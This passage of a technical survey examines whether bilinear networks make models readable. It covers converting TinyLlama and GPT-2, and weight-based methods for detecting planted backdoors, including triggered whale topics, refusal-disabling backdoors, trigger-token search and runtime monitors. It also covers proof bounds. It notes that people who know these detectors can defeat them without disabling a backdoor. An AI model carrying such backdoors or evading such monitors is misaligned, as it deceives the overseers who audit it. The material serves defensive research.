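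| Linear attention only (*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*) | Several designs | 0.1–0.35 on a recall test, against 0.42 | Depends on the design, usually not the whole layer |
| Three linear layers per softmax layer (*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*) | Several designs | Little or none | Not the softmax layers |

The best evidence of competitive performance and the best evidence of readability come from different models. Researchers have traced the three-layer χ-net's features back to recognisable digits and have read a negation circuit in a six-layer model of children's stories. Riggs's models are the most competitive fully bilinear ones, but he has not yet published a reading of them. They need about 4% more data and have most of the algebra needed for a reading, but without a published reading, the 4% figure does not establish how much more data a readable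 language model would need.

### Converting a trained model

Training from scratch is expensive, so it would be convenient to take an existing model and make it readable. For the MLP layers, there is a neat way to do this. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer has a setting, β:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

Most models use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function becomes x/2, which is linear, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the factor of ½. Lowering β from 1 to 0 therefore turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one.

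Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily over the first 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then continued fine-tuning for another 280 million. The fine-tuning text differed from the original training data, so they compared the result with a copy of TinyLlama that had the same fine-tuning but kept its gates. The bilinear version's loss was about 0.05 higher, which means about 5% higher perplexity. The difference was still shrinking when they stopped.

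That is a modest drop in performance for a conversion that used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training and ran on a single graphics processor. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule for removing the gate and expect a better one to help. Their earlier experiment, with about 105 million tokens, suggests that the schedule may not matter much, since removing the gate at once or gradually led to the same loss. More training seems more likely to reduce the gap.

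The converted TinyLlama still has its softmax attention and normalisation layers, so only its MLP layers became readable. Pearce and colleagues report the model's loss but don't report reading its weights.

Fine-tuning can also remove normalisation. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) removed LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation, from the smallest GPT-2 model. He replaced the division that depends on the input with division by a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model on about 500 million tokens to recover. The loss rose by about 0.05. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) did the same for all sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by about 0.03. The amount of training needed grew more slowly than model size.

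These results show that a trained model can do without input-dependent rescaling, but they may not carry over to newer models. GPT-2 has ordinary MLP layers, whose output grows roughly in proportion to a large input. The output of a gated or bilinear layer grows with the square of the input's size, so removing the rescaling is riskier there. A fully polynomial language model would need changes to the MLP layers, the normalisation and the attention, and no published conversion seems to have combined all three.

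### Replacing layers by formula

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose derived formulas that use the weights of an ordinary or gated MLP to compute the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the MLP. The conversion needs no training, and the polynomial only describes the model, which stays unchanged.

A single ReLU shows how good such a description can be and where it fails. If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with average 0 and spread 1, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is approximately

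ReLU(x) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x²

This accounts for about 97% of the variation in the ReLU's output. At x = 2 and x = −2, it is almost exactly right. But it gets worse further out:

| Input | ReLU | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 15.1 |
| −4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.1 |

Inputs beyond 4 in either direction occur about once in 16,000 draws, so these errors hardly affect the average. The formula uses no dataset, but it assumes a distribution of inputs and is accurate only for inputs that are common under it. A high average score therefore does not limit how large the error can be on an unusual input. A higher degree reduces the error on common inputs but does not remove this problem.

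### Does the copy keep the original's rare behaviour?

A reading of a converted model describes the copy and may not apply to the original. This may be good enough for ordinary behaviour, because a small difference in loss means that the two models usually make similar predictions. But a small difference is very weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a trigger appears once in a million tokens and the copy's loss on that token is higher by 10, an enormous error, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is 1/5,000 of the 0.05 difference measured for TinyLlama.

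Conversion could remove dormant behaviour or add it. Removing the gates disturbs every computation in the MLP layers, and fine-tuning repairs only those used on the fine-tuning text. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in that text may therefore stop working in the copy while remaining in the original, and a reader who found nothing suspicious in the copy would be falsely reassured. If the backdoor survives, a reader could find it in the copy and then test the original for it. The copy could also have odd behaviour that the original never had.

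Pearce and colleagues did not test any of this. A fairly simple direct test would be to plant backdoors in a model, convert it, and count how many still respond to their triggers. Even a high survival rate would hold only for the kinds of backdoor tested.

Tensor similarity also cannot show whether the copy is faithful, because the original network is not multilinear. The only general way to compare the two is to run them on inputs, which again raises the problem of finding the right inputs.

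The problem disappears if people use the copy instead of the original, because the reading then describes the deployed model. However, every user then gets a model that is worse by 0.05. For safety purposes, being able to read the deployed model seems the stronger reason to convert it.

### Two other routes

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries to make each unit of a transformer understandable without making the whole network a polynomial. The design keeps the softmax and applies a sigmoid to the information each attention head copies. Every number a head carries is then between 0 and 1, and Oskin treats it as the degree to which some feature is present. Units in the MLP layers multiply such numbers, so that AB means "A and B" and A(1 − B) means "A but not B".

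The sigmoid's output is never negative, so AB is large only when both A and B are. This avoids the bilinear AND gate's unwanted response to two negative inputs. However, the network is no longer a polynomial, so eigendecomposition and tensor similarity do not apply. Oskin also has to look at the texts that activate a unit to find out what it detects, because only the form of the operation is known in advance.

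At 125 million parameters, Oskin's models scored about as well as a conventional model on several language tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. One version had noticeably higher perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and some models that mixed bounded and ordinary attention heads became unstable during training. Between 44% and 62% of the attention channels became selective detectors. When Oskin combined the new attention with the readable MLP layers, the attention in the early layers stopped responding to the input, so the readable part was mainly in the later layers.

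In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers, in which each neuron has only a few connections to trace. They estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

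Compared with that, an extra 4% or 6% of data is negligible. But sparsity reduces the number of connections a person has to follow, whereas a bilinear layer makes all the connections exact without reducing their number. Riggs expects that training bilinear models specifically to be understandable would reduce their capabilities further, but nobody has measured by how much for a language model.

### What nobody has measured

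Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that tensor-based networks "train and function equivalently" to ordinary ones, and cite Shazeer, Pearce and colleagues, and Riggs as evidence that such networks are competitive. But those experiments found small performance gaps in small models, so they don't establish equivalence.

The most important missing result is a scaling law, a curve that shows how loss falls as models and training runs grow. A 4% gap at one size could stay the same, shrink or grow at larger sizes. *Every Attention Matters* fitted such curves for hybrid attention before choosing how many softmax layers to keep. No one appears to have published scaling curves for bilinear attention, even in the months since the work on tensor similarity appeared in May 2026. Riggs doubts that any company would use the design in a leading model if it were, for example, 50% worse at scale.

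Size is the most obvious limit. Tarasov and colleagues put current production models at tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest bilinear language models discussed here have about 500 million when trained from scratch and 1.1 billion when converted. None of them has been further trained to follow instructions as an assistant. Such training can change a model's behavior without changing its loss on ordinary text much, so its effect on a bilinear model's performance would need separate tests.

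Riggs also argues that readable models do not need to compete with the largest ones. A company might accept a less capable model for a single task, such as driving a car, if it could be more confident that the model would not fail. The relevant comparison would then be with other small models built for the same task, and there are no such comparisons for bilinear language models.

A small research group could easily afford some of the missing experiments, such as a first scaling curve up to 500 million parameters with a recall test at each size. Riggs spent about $500 on computing for all his runs. He considers reading the existing models more urgent, and estimates that only four or five people work on them full time.

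## Do weight readings reveal behaviour that tests miss?

A network whose weights reveal a backdoor that ordinary tests miss would be worth training on a few percent more data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea on a bilinear network. They planted a backdoor in a classifier of house numbers and compared several ways of detecting it.

### A backdoor in a digit classifier

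The network had a single bilinear layer and learned to label the SVHN digits. In a later phase of training, it also learned to label images with a small black diamond in the upper-right corner as 9s, and it did so for 96% of them. On ordinary images, accuracy stayed at 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown anything wrong.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured the similarity between checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network, from before and after it learned the backdoor. They summarised each measure by a number called Δ:

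Δ = average similarity within the before and after groups − average similarity across them

For example, if checkpoints in the same group have an average similarity of 0.95 and checkpoints in different groups average 0.71, then Δ is 0.24. A measure that does not detect the backdoor gives a Δ close to zero.

| Measure | What it requires | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | Ordinary images | 0.09 |
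| Outputs on images with the diamond | Knowledge of the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | Weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | Weights | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | Weights | 0.43 |

The images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but using them requires already knowing the trigger. Of the measures that do not require the trigger, tensor similarity did best, especially for the output "9" alone. This is good evidence that weights can reveal a change that barely affects behaviour on ordinary inputs.

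The exact numbers are harder to interpret, because the measures don't share a scale. For example, a measure that gives every pair of checkpoints a similarity between 0.9 and 1 cannot have a Δ above 0.1, however well it separates the groups. The paper also reports no Δ for the same amount of further training without a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the 0.24 comes from the diamond. Most of it probably does, because further training on unchanged data in the forgetting experiment had little effect on the part of the tensor for "9".

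### Detecting a change and finding a behaviour

All these scores compare a network with earlier versions of itself, so an auditor needs at least one earlier version they trust. Even then, a low similarity shows only that the network has changed, as it does with any further training. A network that had learned to read 9s in an unfamiliar typeface might also have a low similarity for the output "9". The auditor can use the score to decide which output to investigate, but not to learn whether the change is harmful or that a diamond triggers it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detection more thoroughly than attribution.

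In a one-layer network, an auditor could probably subtract the old interaction matrix for "9" from the new one and decompose the difference into eigenvectors. These would be the input patterns whose effect on the output changed most, and projecting them back to the pixels might produce a picture of the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not report trying this, but Pearce and colleagues used a similar calculation to display the stray pixels that overfitted networks rely on.

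The test was also easy because the network had only one layer and nobody tried to hide the backdoor from the method.

### Monitoring ordinary models with weight differences

Comparing a model with an earlier version does not require a bilinear design. Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and decompose the difference of each matrix:

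ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term is a change that fine-tuning made. When the matrix receives an input that matches vᵢ, the suspect model adds an extra amount of the direction uᵢ to the residual stream. The terms with the largest singular values σᵢ are the largest changes.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor models while they run. They kept the top 20 directions from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix, or 40 per layer. For each direction, the monitor records the range of cosine similarities with the model's activations on normal traffic, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range.

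The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If n inputs are all of the same kind, the latest one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model would have 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the limit would be about 0.26%.

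Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on language models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its answer. In the ninth, it flagged 67% by that point, and only 27% before the answer began. They attribute this to trigger words that were also common in normal traffic, and report a much better result with different words. False alarms were below 1% in every set-up.

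On five of the models, the weight directions caught more triggered inputs than a simpler baseline that measures how far a model's activations differ from those of the base model. With 2% false alarms allowed, the baseline caught between 12% and 97% of triggered inputs, depending on the model, while the weight directions caught at least 98.7% on every model.

However, the monitor can recognise a backdoor only when someone uses it, so it helps protect a deployed model but can't find a trigger that nobody has tried. Zhong and Raghunathan note that in an audit before release, their method finds only behaviours that appear in the sampled traffic.

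### Screening without running the model

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for backdoors in LoRA adapters without running them. These adapters are small sets of additional weights that people share online to customise a language model. The researchers calculated five statistics for each adapter's update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including how much of the update lies along its largest singular direction. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these 20 numbers whether an adapter had a backdoor.

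Three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, each had their own classifier. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored adapters in its test set. With only 50 clean adapters per test set, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Among 10,000 clean adapters, a 6% rate would mean 600 false alarms.

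Each classifier also learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and the test set contained the same two kinds of backdoor as the training set. The result shows that known kinds of backdoor can leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, but a new kind might look different. The classifier outputs only yes or no, so an auditor would still have to find out what a suspicious adapter does.

### Naming the hidden behaviour

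The translation into vocabulary space described earlier can give more specific answers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) applied it to weight differences in Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model. They took the largest directions that fine-tuning added to the matrices writing to the residual stream, and translated each into a ranked list of tokens. Their best method first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how the base model's later layers will transform it. Fitting this matrix requires running the base model on ordinary text, so the reading depends partly on inputs, but the auditor doesn't have to run the fine-tuned model.

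One model has a backdoor that makes it bring up whales when the prompt contains a trigger. It did so on 94% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. A second version showed much less trace of the backdoor in its answers to ordinary prompts. The table gives the highest rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

| What the auditor compares with the base model | First version | Version with less trace |
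|---|---|---|
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, using the unembedding alone | 28 | 17 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

The first version did not mention whales on ordinary prompts, but it gave whale words slightly higher probabilities than the base model did, so comparing those probabilities was enough to find the topic. In the second version, comparing outputs and activations did not reveal the topic, but reading the weights still worked. This is the section's clearest case of weights revealing a behaviour that tests on ordinary text miss.

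The best weight method did almost as well on the other backdoors. It ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. They chose these words in advance to score the method, which a real auditor could not do. But the whale model would not have been hard for an auditor to read, because the other nine entries in its top ten were word fragments and function words such as "the" and "for".

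Such a list can mislead. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Whale words did not rank high in the controls for the whale backdoor. For one backdoor that switches off refusals of harmful requests, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal in both models, but not that a trigger could switch it off in one of them. Similarly, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce much the same list as the one with the hidden trigger.

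Examples of these backdoors also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a large fine-tuning run with only a few such examples, where the leading directions might reflect only the legitimate changes.

### Naming the trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger itself. If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a particular token, the matrices that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar multiplies the weight difference by xₜ, the base model's internal representation of token t, and measures the length of the result:

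s(t) = ‖ΔW xₜ‖

This score is of little use by itself, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in a few clean fine-tuned models, and divides by the usual spread:

z(t) = (s(t) − average of s(t) in clean models) / spread of s(t) in clean models

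The suspected trigger is the token with the highest z, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. In all 14 backdoored models, this token was part of the real trigger phrase. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed most of the procedure before creating the triggers for this test.

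The same calculation can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a different learning rate from the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the calculation flagged none of the six. Six models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

The 14 models were fine-tuned versions of SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both small by current standards, and all learned the same artificial task. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites another detector that separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was much closer to chance at 7 billion.

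The changed weights that point to the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of the training but does not explain how the backdoor works. Petrowitsch and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their own method for finding triggers. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of their five backdoors, but also ranked it high in the control models, which were trained on the same words without learning a backdoor. An auditor would have to run the model to test each candidate.

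Both papers also report that someone who knows how a weight-based method works can defeat it without disabling the backdoor.

### Does the bilinear design add anything?

The methods differ in what an auditor needs and what the auditor gets in return:

| Method | Needed besides the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor similarity (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues) | Earlier checkpoints | Size of the change and the output affected |
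| Monitoring (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Base model and normal traffic | Inputs that may contain a trigger |
| Adapter screening (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 500 labelled adapters | Yes or no |
| Token lists (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Base model and ordinary text | Words related to the change |
| Trigger search (Khilar) | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | A token from the trigger |

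When a trusted base model is available, the methods for ordinary transformers have revealed more than tensor similarity has. They have identified hidden topics and trigger words in language models, while tensor similarity has identified the affected output of a small digit classifier. The SVHN experiment does not show that a bilinear network is easier to check, because it compared tensor similarity with only one other weight-based measure, the cosine similarity of the weight matrices. It did not test the singular vectors of the weight difference, which several of the more successful methods are based on.

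The bilinear design has one clear theoretical advantage over ordinary weight differences, which depend on the order of the neurons. When Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged and rescaled the neurons of the whale model without changing its function, their best weight method ranked the first whale word 101st instead of first. Tensor similarity would not have changed. This advantage matters less when the suspect model was fine-tuned directly from the base model, because its neurons normally stay in the same places. It would matter more when comparing models trained separately.

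The other possible advantage is completeness. In a one-layer bilinear network, the difference between two tensors gives the exact change in the output for every input, including inputs with the trigger, whereas the token lists from an ordinary model only suggest what changed. But nobody has yet used this description to recover a trigger from a backdoored bilinear network, so the advantage is still hypothetical.

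Comparing a model with a reference cannot reveal a problem that both share. If the base model already contains a backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. A developer who trains a model from scratch may have no trusted version to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing a model's weights without a base model, and their results ranged from perfect detection to near chance. An exact description of a bilinear network should be most useful in these cases, because it does not depend on a reference. The closest example is the hidden labelling rule that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear digit classifier, but unlike a backdoor, that rule determined the network's answer to every image.

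### A stronger test

A more convincing test would use bilinear language models with several layers and give the auditors no reference model. One team would train a set of models, some with backdoors and some without. Some of the clean models would have unusual but harmless specialities, so that the auditors could not succeed just by looking for anything strange. The auditors, a separate team, would receive only the weights, without knowing how many models had backdoors or what kinds to expect. For each model, they would say whether it had a backdoor and, if so, what it did and what triggered it. The first team could then check the answers by running the models.

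A third team should test the same models by running them, without decomposing their weights, to show whether reading the weights reveals anything that ordinary testing misses. Comparing the models with ordinary transformers trained on the same data would show whether the bilinear design helps. The test would also need enough clean models to measure the false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 5%, the auditors would have to examine at least 59 clean models with no false alarms.

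## Could a weight reading prove that a dormant behaviour is absent?

A single input that triggers a dormant behaviour shows that a network has it, but showing that a network has none requires a claim about every input, including those nobody would think to try. Bilinear layers might make such claims possible. A circuit read from the weights leaves some weights out, and Pearce and colleagues write that "we could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs by quantifying the residual weights". They did not attempt this, but the mathematics for a single layer is simple enough to work out.

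### What a proof has to state

The standard claim in neural network verification is that every input in an allowed set produces an output in a safe set. A proof needs a formal description of both sets, an exact description of what the network computes, and a bound on the output that holds for every allowed input.

Bilinear networks supply the exact account, but the auditor still has to define precisely which inputs the proof covers. Suppose the auditor of a house-number classifier wants to prove that no small patch can turn another digit into a 9. No formula defines the set of all images of other digits, so the auditor would have to use a set that can be defined, such as every image that differs from one of a thousand test images only in a particular 25-pixel corner. The proof would not cover other images or patches elsewhere.

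Such a claim also rules out inputs that fool the network by accident, as well as planted backdoors. Ordinary networks often have such inputs, like the patterns Pearce and colleagues calculated for their digit classifiers. If the allowed set includes one, the claim is false, so no method can prove it, even if the network has no backdoor.

### Bounds for one bilinear layer

The output of a bilinear layer along a chosen direction is Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix. The squares (eᵢ·x)² add up to the squared length of the input, |x|². The output therefore cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue times |x|², and it cannot fall below the smallest eigenvalue times |x|²:

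λ_min |x|² ≤ xᵀQx ≤ λ_max |x|²

Inputs along the matching eigenvectors reach these limits, so no tighter bounds hold for all inputs of that length. For the AND gate discussed earlier, the eigenvalues are +½ and −½. The input (1, 1) has squared length 2, so its output can be at most 1, which is what the gate produces.

The same formula bounds the error in a simplified reading. If a reader keeps only the leading eigenvectors, the discarded terms can change the output by at most |x|² times the largest absolute value among the discarded eigenvalues. This bound doesn't depend on the number of discarded terms, because the squared projections of x onto the eigenvectors sum to at most |x|². For example, if the reader discards 500 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01 in absolute value, and the input has length 10, the discarded terms together can change the output by at most 1.

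This requires a limit on the length of the input. Normalisation provides one, although it complicates other parts of the analysis. In a model with 256 dimensions, RMSNorm without learned scaling factors gives every input a length of 16, the square root of 256.

The bound can be far too pessimistic if the allowed inputs don't include every direction. The AND gate has an eigenvalue of −½, so its output can be negative, but if both inputs are zero or positive, as SAE features are, their product never is. This is easy to see with two inputs, but deciding whether a quadratic in many such inputs can go negative is NP-hard, according to a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi cited in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009). No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. So even for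 a single bilinear layer, the exact worst case can be easy or hard to find, depending on which inputs the auditor allows.

### Checking every token

A language model's raw inputs come from a finite list. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a table of every token's effect on the score of every possible next token has 4,096² entries, or about 16.8 million. A computer can calculate them all and report the largest. If attention contributes nothing, this calculation is a complete proof about the model's direct path and its bilinear layer.

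With one softmax attention head, the proof takes a little more work. The head adds a weighted average of vectors from the earlier positions, and its weights can take any values from 0 to 1 that sum to 1, so there are infinitely many possible inputs to the MLP layer. But one can still bound the output by looking only at pairs. Let e be the current token's embedding, and let vⱼ be what the head copies from token j, with attention weight aⱼ. The input to the bilinear layer is e + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Since the weights sum to 1, this equals Σⱼ aⱼ(e + vⱼ), and the output is

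Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼaₖ (e + vⱼ)ᵀQ(e + vₖ)

The products aⱼaₖ are never negative and sum to 1, so this is a weighted average of the numbers (e + vⱼ)ᵀQ(e + vₖ) and cannot exceed the largest of them. For each of the 4,096 current tokens there are about 8.4 million pairs to check, or 34 billion in total, which is practical. The resulting bound holds for texts of any length and any attention pattern, so the softmax is not an obstacle here. The bound assumes that the model has no normalisation, as in the one-layer model that Pearce and colleagues trained on children's stories.

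With several attention heads, the auditor has to bound some of the terms separately, which makes the result looser. In a second layer, the vectors being mixed depend on the whole text rather than on single tokens, so the auditor would have to check whole texts. Even at a length of 12 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible texts.

### A small leftover that matters

Comparing two networks or simplifying one usually leaves a small difference, and a constructed example shows what it can do. Take a layer with 256 inputs and a symmetric interaction matrix Q whose squared entries sum to 1, so that its norm is 1. Its diagonal sums to zero, which makes its average output zero on random inputs. It also ignores one direction v completely, so that Qv = 0, where v has length one. Now add a small component along that direction:

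Q′ = Q + 0.02vvᵀ

The cosine similarity of the two matrices is 1/√1.0004, or about 0.9998. The Gaussian version of the score, which measures average agreement on random inputs, is about 0.9997. By either measure the two layers are nearly the same.

When the input's coordinates are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the typical size of the output is √2, or about 1.4, and the added component contributes 0.02 on average. But an input of length 16 along v gives 0.02 × 16² = 5.12, where the original layer gives zero. That is about 3.6 times the typical output and could be enough to change the model's answer.

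The difference between the average and the worst case comes from the number of dimensions. A random input spreads its length over 256 directions, so only about 1/256 of its squared length falls along v, but an attacker can choose an input that lies entirely along v. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the same component could add 82.

Ranking the eigenvectors by the size of their eigenvalues would not help to find it. The other 255 eigenvalues of Q′ have a typical size of about 0.06, so v ranks near the bottom and would be among the first directions that truncation removes. The largest possible output of the whole layer would not reveal it either. The squared eigenvalues of Q sum to 1, so at least one eigenvalue has a size of 0.06 or more, and the original layer could already produce an output of about 16, positive or negative, in some other direction.

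Under the bound on discarded terms, a reader who discards eigenvalues of up to 0.02 has to allow for an unexplained change of up to 5.12 in the output. To keep that change below 0.1, the reader could discard only eigenvalues below about 0.0004. A similarity score also gives a bound. If two symmetric matrices both have norm 1 and their similarity is s, their difference has norm √(2(1 − s)), and the largest possible change in the output is at most that norm times |x|². For inputs of length 16, guaranteeing a change of less than 0.1 requires a similarity above about 0.99999992, so a score that seems very high can still be much too low.

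Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that a measure independent of any dataset could support stronger claims, such as that a model has no backdoors. Their measure covers all inputs but averages over them, so only a score of exactly 1 proves that two models are equivalent. That proof would help an auditor who already has a clean model and wants to compare another model with it.

### Why depth makes the problem harder

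The gap between average and worst case widens quickly in deeper networks. The table extends the example to polynomials of higher degree, again with 256 inputs, a main tensor of norm 1 and an added component of size 0.02.

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Typical output on random inputs | Added output on the worst input of length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 5.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 1,311 |
| 3 | 8 | 201 | 86 million |

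The similarity of the two tensors is about 0.9998 in every row. Dooms and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee for a whole network, that truncation changes its tensor by at most a chosen fraction of the tensor's norm. This also bounds how much the output can change, but for a three-layer network that bound would usually be too large to be useful.

One could instead look for the worst input directly. For one layer this is an eigenvalue problem, which computers solve quickly, but Hillar and Lim show that the corresponding problems for higher degrees are NP-hard. Finding the largest value of a cubic on inputs of length one is already NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a polynomial of degree 4 ever goes negative. Their proof of the second result uses polynomials of the form

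Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ²

Two stacked bilinear layers can easily compute this polynomial. The first layer squares each input, and the second combines the squares in pairs. The difficulty therefore arises even for polynomials that bilinear networks can represent.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. The three-layer digit classifier that Dooms and colleagues analysed, for example, used only a few directions between layers. But nobody has shown that trained networks are easy in general.

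Mathematicians can also prove some bounds without solving the whole problem. To show that a polynomial p never exceeds a number c, it is enough to write c − p(x) as a sum of squares, since squares are never negative. This works for many polynomials, but sometimes c − p(x) has no such form even though the bound is true. The search for one can also take a lot of computation. For a general polynomial with 256 inputs, it involves a matrix with 33,153 rows at degree 4 and 186 million rows at degree 8.

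The method that takes the least computation is to bound each layer separately and combine the results, but small errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer's bound is twice as large as it needs to be, the second layer squares the first layer's factor of 2 and its own loose bound doubles the result, so the combined bound is 8 times too large. After three layers it is 128 times too large, and after twelve the factor has more than 1,200 digits.

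### What researchers have verified

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) presents the first verification method for networks that use multiplication instead of activation functions. These networks differ slightly from stacked bilinear layers because each layer multiplies the previous result by a new linear function of the original input, so the polynomial's degree rises by one per layer instead of doubling.

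The method tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every image close to a given test image. "Close" means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. For each wrong class, the method looks for the smallest possible margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. If this margin is positive for every wrong class, no change of that size can produce a wrong answer.

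Finding the smallest margin is difficult because the margin can have many separate low points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler function that lies below it everywhere in the allowed region and has only one valley. For a single input z between l and u, and a margin g(z), the simpler function is

g(z) + α(z − l)(z − u)

The added term is never positive between l and u, and a large enough α bends the function upwards so that a computer can reliably find its minimum. Suppose g(z) = 1.2 − z² for inputs between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.2. With α = 2, the simpler function is z² − 0.8, whose minimum is −0.8, so the test is inconclusive. The method then splits the region in half. Between 0 and 1, the simpler function is z² − 2z + 1.2, whose minimum is 0.2, and the minimum for the other half is also 0.2. Both minimums are positive, which proves the claim. Given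 enough time, repeated splitting will settle any claim of this kind, unless the smallest margin is exactly zero.

A cruder method, which tracks only the range of possible values through each layer, could not verify a single image in any of the tests. It treats two factors as independent even when they come from the same input. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, it gives x(1 − x) an upper bound of 1, when the true maximum is ¼.

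The table gives some results for the new method with convolutional networks. The last column excludes images for which the method found a change that fools the network.

| Images | Degree | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Most that could be robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 0.026 | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 0.3 | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
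| CIFAR10 | 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 38.1% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

CIFAR10 and STL10 are sets of small colour photographs, and 1/255 is a single step of brightness. Most of the results are close to the best possible, but the result for the degree-4 network on CIFAR10 is far below it. The STL10 test took about 41 minutes, apparently for each image, so the researchers used only 360 images. They acknowledge that the method "does not scale to high-degree" networks. They compared the quality of the bounds up to degree 7, but the verified accuracies are only for degrees 2 and 4. A stack of only three bilinear layers has degree 8.

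These proofs also cover very few inputs. The black diamond in the SVHN experiment changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it lies outside all the small neighbourhoods in the table. In the second row, where the neighbourhood is larger, the method could fool the network on every image, so there was nothing to prove. Verifying a larger region would require a more robust network as well as a better proof method.

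In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layer, to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. They used an understanding of the network to construct shorter proofs from the weights, and found that a more faithful explanation of the model gave a tighter bound on its accuracy.

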